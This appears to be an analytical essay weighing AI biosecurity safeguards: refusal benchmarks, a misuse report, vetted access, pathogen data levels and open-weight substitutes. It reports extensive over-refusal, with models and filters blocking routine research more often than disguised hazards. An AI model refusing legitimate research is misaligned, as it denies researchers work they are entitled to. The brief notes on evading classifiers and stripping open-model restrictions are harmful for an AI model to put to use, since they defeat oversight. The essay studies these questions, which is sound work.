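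BioSecBench-Refusal, published in July, tests AI agents on whole research tasks. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research, and 46 fictional tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports the results for 16 configurations, each a model combined with the software that lets it use tools. The configurations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones.

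Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Refusing the same overall share of tasks at random would have stopped more of the hazardous ones. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), and LatchBio concluded that the filters were reacting to wording. A filter may therefore block a legitimate analysis that mentions pathogens and miss a hazard hidden in a data file.

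Most refusals came from a filter that the provider runs before the model starts on the task. This filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused only another 4%. When LatchBio instead asked models to judge whether someone should accept a task, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok identified somewhat more of the hazards, 14.5% to 19.6% compared with 13%. These figures are preliminary because the filters blocked so many tasks that few judgements from the models themselves remained.

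SecureBio's BioTIER uses questions instead of tasks. Fifteen experts wrote the 542 questions, which *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides into three classes according to who should get an answer.

| Class of question | Number | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance: the most dangerous information | 249 | Nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers only |
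| Related biology: harmless, though sometimes close to a dangerous topic | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the questions in the first two classes, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. The models differed much less on harmless questions. Most answered nearly all of these, and the most restrictive answered 75%. The harmless questions they refused were mostly close to a dangerous topic.

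The two tests use different definitions of legitimate work. Some of LatchBio's routine tasks would probably fall in BioTIER's middle class, which SecureBio wants models to refuse for the general public. A virologist refused help with such a task loses real work, but the model may have done what its developer intended. A high refusal rate on routine research therefore includes both classifier mistakes and intended refusals made because the model doesn't know who is asking.

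The tests also simulate different attackers. The subject of BioTIER's dangerous questions is fairly obvious, and the best models refuse nearly all of them. LatchBio's experts wrote their hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, and the same kind of safeguard often failed. Someone who can disguise a hazard as credible research already knows a good deal of biology, and may gain less from the model than a beginner who asks directly. If most of the added risk comes from beginners, the filters prevent more of it than LatchBio's figures suggest, but they prevent less if it comes from trained biologists.

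Neither test measures lives saved or lost. A refused researcher can do the analysis by hand, reword the request or use another model, so a 40% refusal rate does not mean 40% of the benefit disappears. The delay may matter little for one task but a great deal for a laboratory that faces it every day.

Companies also change their safeguards often. SecureBio found that, over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began to refuse almost 30% more of the dangerous questions, without refusing more harmless ones, after Google added a filter outside the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro became less strict over the same period, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 barely changed. Google's result is the most encouraging because it shows that a company can sometimes reduce the danger without making its model less useful to ordinary users.

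### When nobody can tell what the work is for

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a rare account of how people use these models outside tests. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

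Anthropic also described five cases in more detail, three involving viruses and two involving venoms or toxins. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, their countries and the agents they studied, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company took the cases as evidence that states of concern are using its models for dual-use research, not as evidence of an imminent threat.

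Even an honest answer from the scientists might not settle the matter. Anthropic cited the Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

This uncertainty matters because the same project belongs on opposite sides of the calculation depending on its purpose. If it leads to a vaccine, a model's help adds to B, the lives saved. If it leads to a weapon, the help adds to Δp. Suppose, as an illustration, that helping one such project saves 5 lives a year if the work is peaceful, and adds 0.1% to the yearly chance of an attack if it belongs to a weapons programme. Let w be the probability that it does. Helping breaks even when

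(1 − w) × 5 = w × 0.001 × E[H]

With an average toll of 3,000, the company should help unless w, the probability that the project is for weapons, exceeds about 63%. With an average toll of 690,000, it should refuse if w is above 0.7%, so a reviewer who is 99% sure that a project is peaceful would still have to turn it down. Nobody can judge a stranger's intentions that precisely from a series of technical questions, so under a fat tail the rule means refusing nearly all work of this kind from people the company can't identify.

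Peaceful intent doesn't remove the danger either. Anthropic noted that research on making a virus more dangerous also risks an accident, and others can misuse the published results. These risks would remain even if w were zero.

The classifiers' effect varied by subject. In one of the virus cases, they confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers largely did not impede the two toxin projects. Anthropic said this was by design, because it had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

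That priority makes sense if extreme outcomes account for most of the average toll, because a fat tail is most plausible for agents that spread. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so Anthropic could relax Fable 5's restrictions on toxicology before those on virology, although an attack with a toxin could still cause mass casualties.

### Vetted researchers and restricted data

Anthropic concluded that a classifier that sees only the text of a request can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. It proposed tiered access, in which users who prove who they are and where they work get answers that the general public doesn't.

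The programme has grown slowly. In late August, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biologists and chemists would have to keep using Opus models for now, while the first participants joined the access programme. In September it released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 was open to everyone and still sent life-science research to Opus, while Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic developed the biology programme with the US government, and at first only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

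As of December 2026, this arrangement is still in place for newer models. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, and researchers apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, the company keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to look for misuse.

Mythos 5.1's protein design results give some idea of what researchers outside the programme miss. Anthropic asked the model to design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and sent the designs to outside laboratories. Nearly half of them worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At that rate, a laboratory that needs ten working proteins would test about 20 designs instead of 67 to 100. This saves time and money early on, but most candidate drugs fail later for other reasons.

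The table extends the invented example. Everyday answers save 200 lives a year and add 0.001% to the yearly chance of attack. Research answers save another 800 lives a year and add 0.2% if anyone can get them. With vetting, they save 600 and add 0.02%.

| Who gets answers about biology | Lives saved a year | Added yearly chance of attack | Net lives a year, average toll 3,000 | Net lives a year, average toll 690,000 |
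|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone, on everyday questions only | 200 | 0.001% | +200 | +193 |
| The same, plus research answers for vetted users | 800 | 0.021% | +799 | +655 |
| Everyone, on everything | 1,000 | 0.201% | +994 | −387 |

Vetting is the best policy in the last column, but in the column before it, vetting leads to about 195 more deaths a year than opening everything. The two policies are equally good when the average toll is about 111,000. An analyst who gives the epidemic-like tail a 10% chance, which makes the average toll 72,000, would open everything, and one who gives it a 20% chance would keep the vetting. Blocking all biology, as Anthropic nearly did in June, is never the best permanent policy with these figures.

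The example assumes that vetting removes 90% of the danger from research answers, but nobody has measured whether it does. One of the virus researchers in Anthropic's September report worked in what the company called a credible institutional setting, so credentials are weak evidence about intent when the possible attacker is a state. Checking credentials is better at screening out individuals acting alone, who seldom have a laboratory or an employer to vouch for them. Scientists at small or foreign institutions lose the most from vetting, and some of them work in places where the next epidemic could begin.

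Restrictions could also apply to the data used to train specialised biology models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover data that could teach a model progressively more dangerous things about viruses, with stricter controls at each level. Level 4 covers data on changes that would make a potentially pandemic virus worse. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England and the United States.

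Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biology models whose developers left out certain viral data, and both did worse on tasks involving viruses. Adding such data back to one of them improved its predictions. This shows that the data matters, but also that anyone who has it can undo the restriction. The proposal therefore concentrates on newly created data that is not yet public.

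To protect the benefits, the proposal would leave most data unrestricted and lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves the most lives. That exemption preserves much of the data's value as a proportional defence.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels rest on an assumption about which data produces which abilities. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental measurements that the upper levels would restrict. If that approach keeps improving, the boundaries between levels will be in the wrong place. The proposal would also do less to limit general chatbots, which can learn a great deal from published papers.

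### When another model will answer

All of these safeguards except the data levels depend on the company keeping control of its model. Developers of open-weight models publish the models themselves, so anyone can download them, run them and remove their restrictions. SecureBio estimated that the best closed models were only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in ability. No open-weight model in its test refused as many as half of the dangerous questions.

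Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked several models an ordinary laboratory question about how a soap-like plant compound helps to remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but all four open-weight models answered. Quick, an expert on the technique, graded each open-weight model's best answer at 70% to 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5. One of the two top-graded answers cost five cents. The test used one harmless question, written and graded by the same person. It shows that researchers can find a substitute for some refused work, but not that open models match the best closed ones on dangerous work.

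Substitutes shrink both the harm and the benefit of refusing. In the invented example, refusing to answer anyone's research questions loses 800 lives a year and, at an average toll of 690,000 deaths, prevents 1,380 expected deaths, a net gain of 580 lives. If researchers and attackers can each get 90% of the same help from an open model, refusing loses 80 lives a year and prevents 138 expected deaths, which is still a net gain, but of only 58 lives.

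The choice reverses if attackers switch to other models more easily than researchers do. Suppose attackers still get 90% of the help elsewhere, but researchers get only half, perhaps because their employers don't allow them to send data to unfamiliar services. Refusing then loses 400 lives and prevents 138 deaths, so the company should answer. If researchers get 90% and attackers only half, refusing loses 80 lives and prevents 690 deaths, so the case for it is much stronger. I know of no reason to expect the two groups to switch equally easily, and the benchmarks don't measure how easily users switch.

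SecureBio concluded that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available. That seems right for anything the open models can already do. For newer abilities, refusing still delays attackers by roughly four months. In the example, refusing research questions for four months prevents 460 expected deaths and loses about 267 lives. If a company keeps refusing as its models improve, attackers would stay about four months behind for as long as the gap between open and closed models lasts, but defenders gain from this only if they can use the best models in the meantime. Vetted access therefore matters more when open models are close behind, because without it researchers face the same four-month delay.

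Data controls could also reduce the risk from open models. Bloomfield and colleagues argued that if people can't get the data needed to retrain a model for dangerous work, developers can release the model openly with less concern. Openness and safety usually conflict, but here restricting a small amount of data would make it safer to share models built without it.

### What the evidence puts into the formula

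The disclosure rule compares B with Δp × E[H]. The evidence from 2026 provides some information about B and Δp but none about E[H].

| Quantity | Measured | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by answering (B) | How often models refuse legitimate tasks, and how well one model designs proteins | How many lives a refused task would have saved |
| Added yearly chance of attack (Δp) | How often models refuse dangerous test questions, and how far open models lag | How many attackers ask, how much the answers help them, and how many real dangerous requests get through |
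| Average toll (E[H]) | Nothing | The tail exponent and the cap |

Even the measured parts don't convert easily into the units of the formula. For example, most of the 35 research efforts were civilian science, and Anthropic couldn't determine the purpose of the rest, so 35 is not a count of possible attackers and can't be turned into a probability of attack.

Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's judgement of Δp. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company's assessment of chemical and biological risk relies largely on subjective evidence. The company had given outside groups a nearly final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The critique recommends that third parties verify the main claims.

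Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported growing calls for government review of new models to replace the current voluntary consultations. Thomas Inglesby, who had argued for the pause in influenza research in 2014, told them that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

A reviewer with access to a company's records could estimate two of the missing numbers fairly well. One is how many refused users were doing legitimate research, and whether they finished it some other way. The other is the share of dangerous requests that get past the classifier, which the reviewer could find by checking a random sample of allowed requests. But if dangerous requests are as rare as one in a million, the reviewer would have to check about 3 million allowed requests and find none dangerous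 to be 95% confident that no more than one in a million is dangerous.
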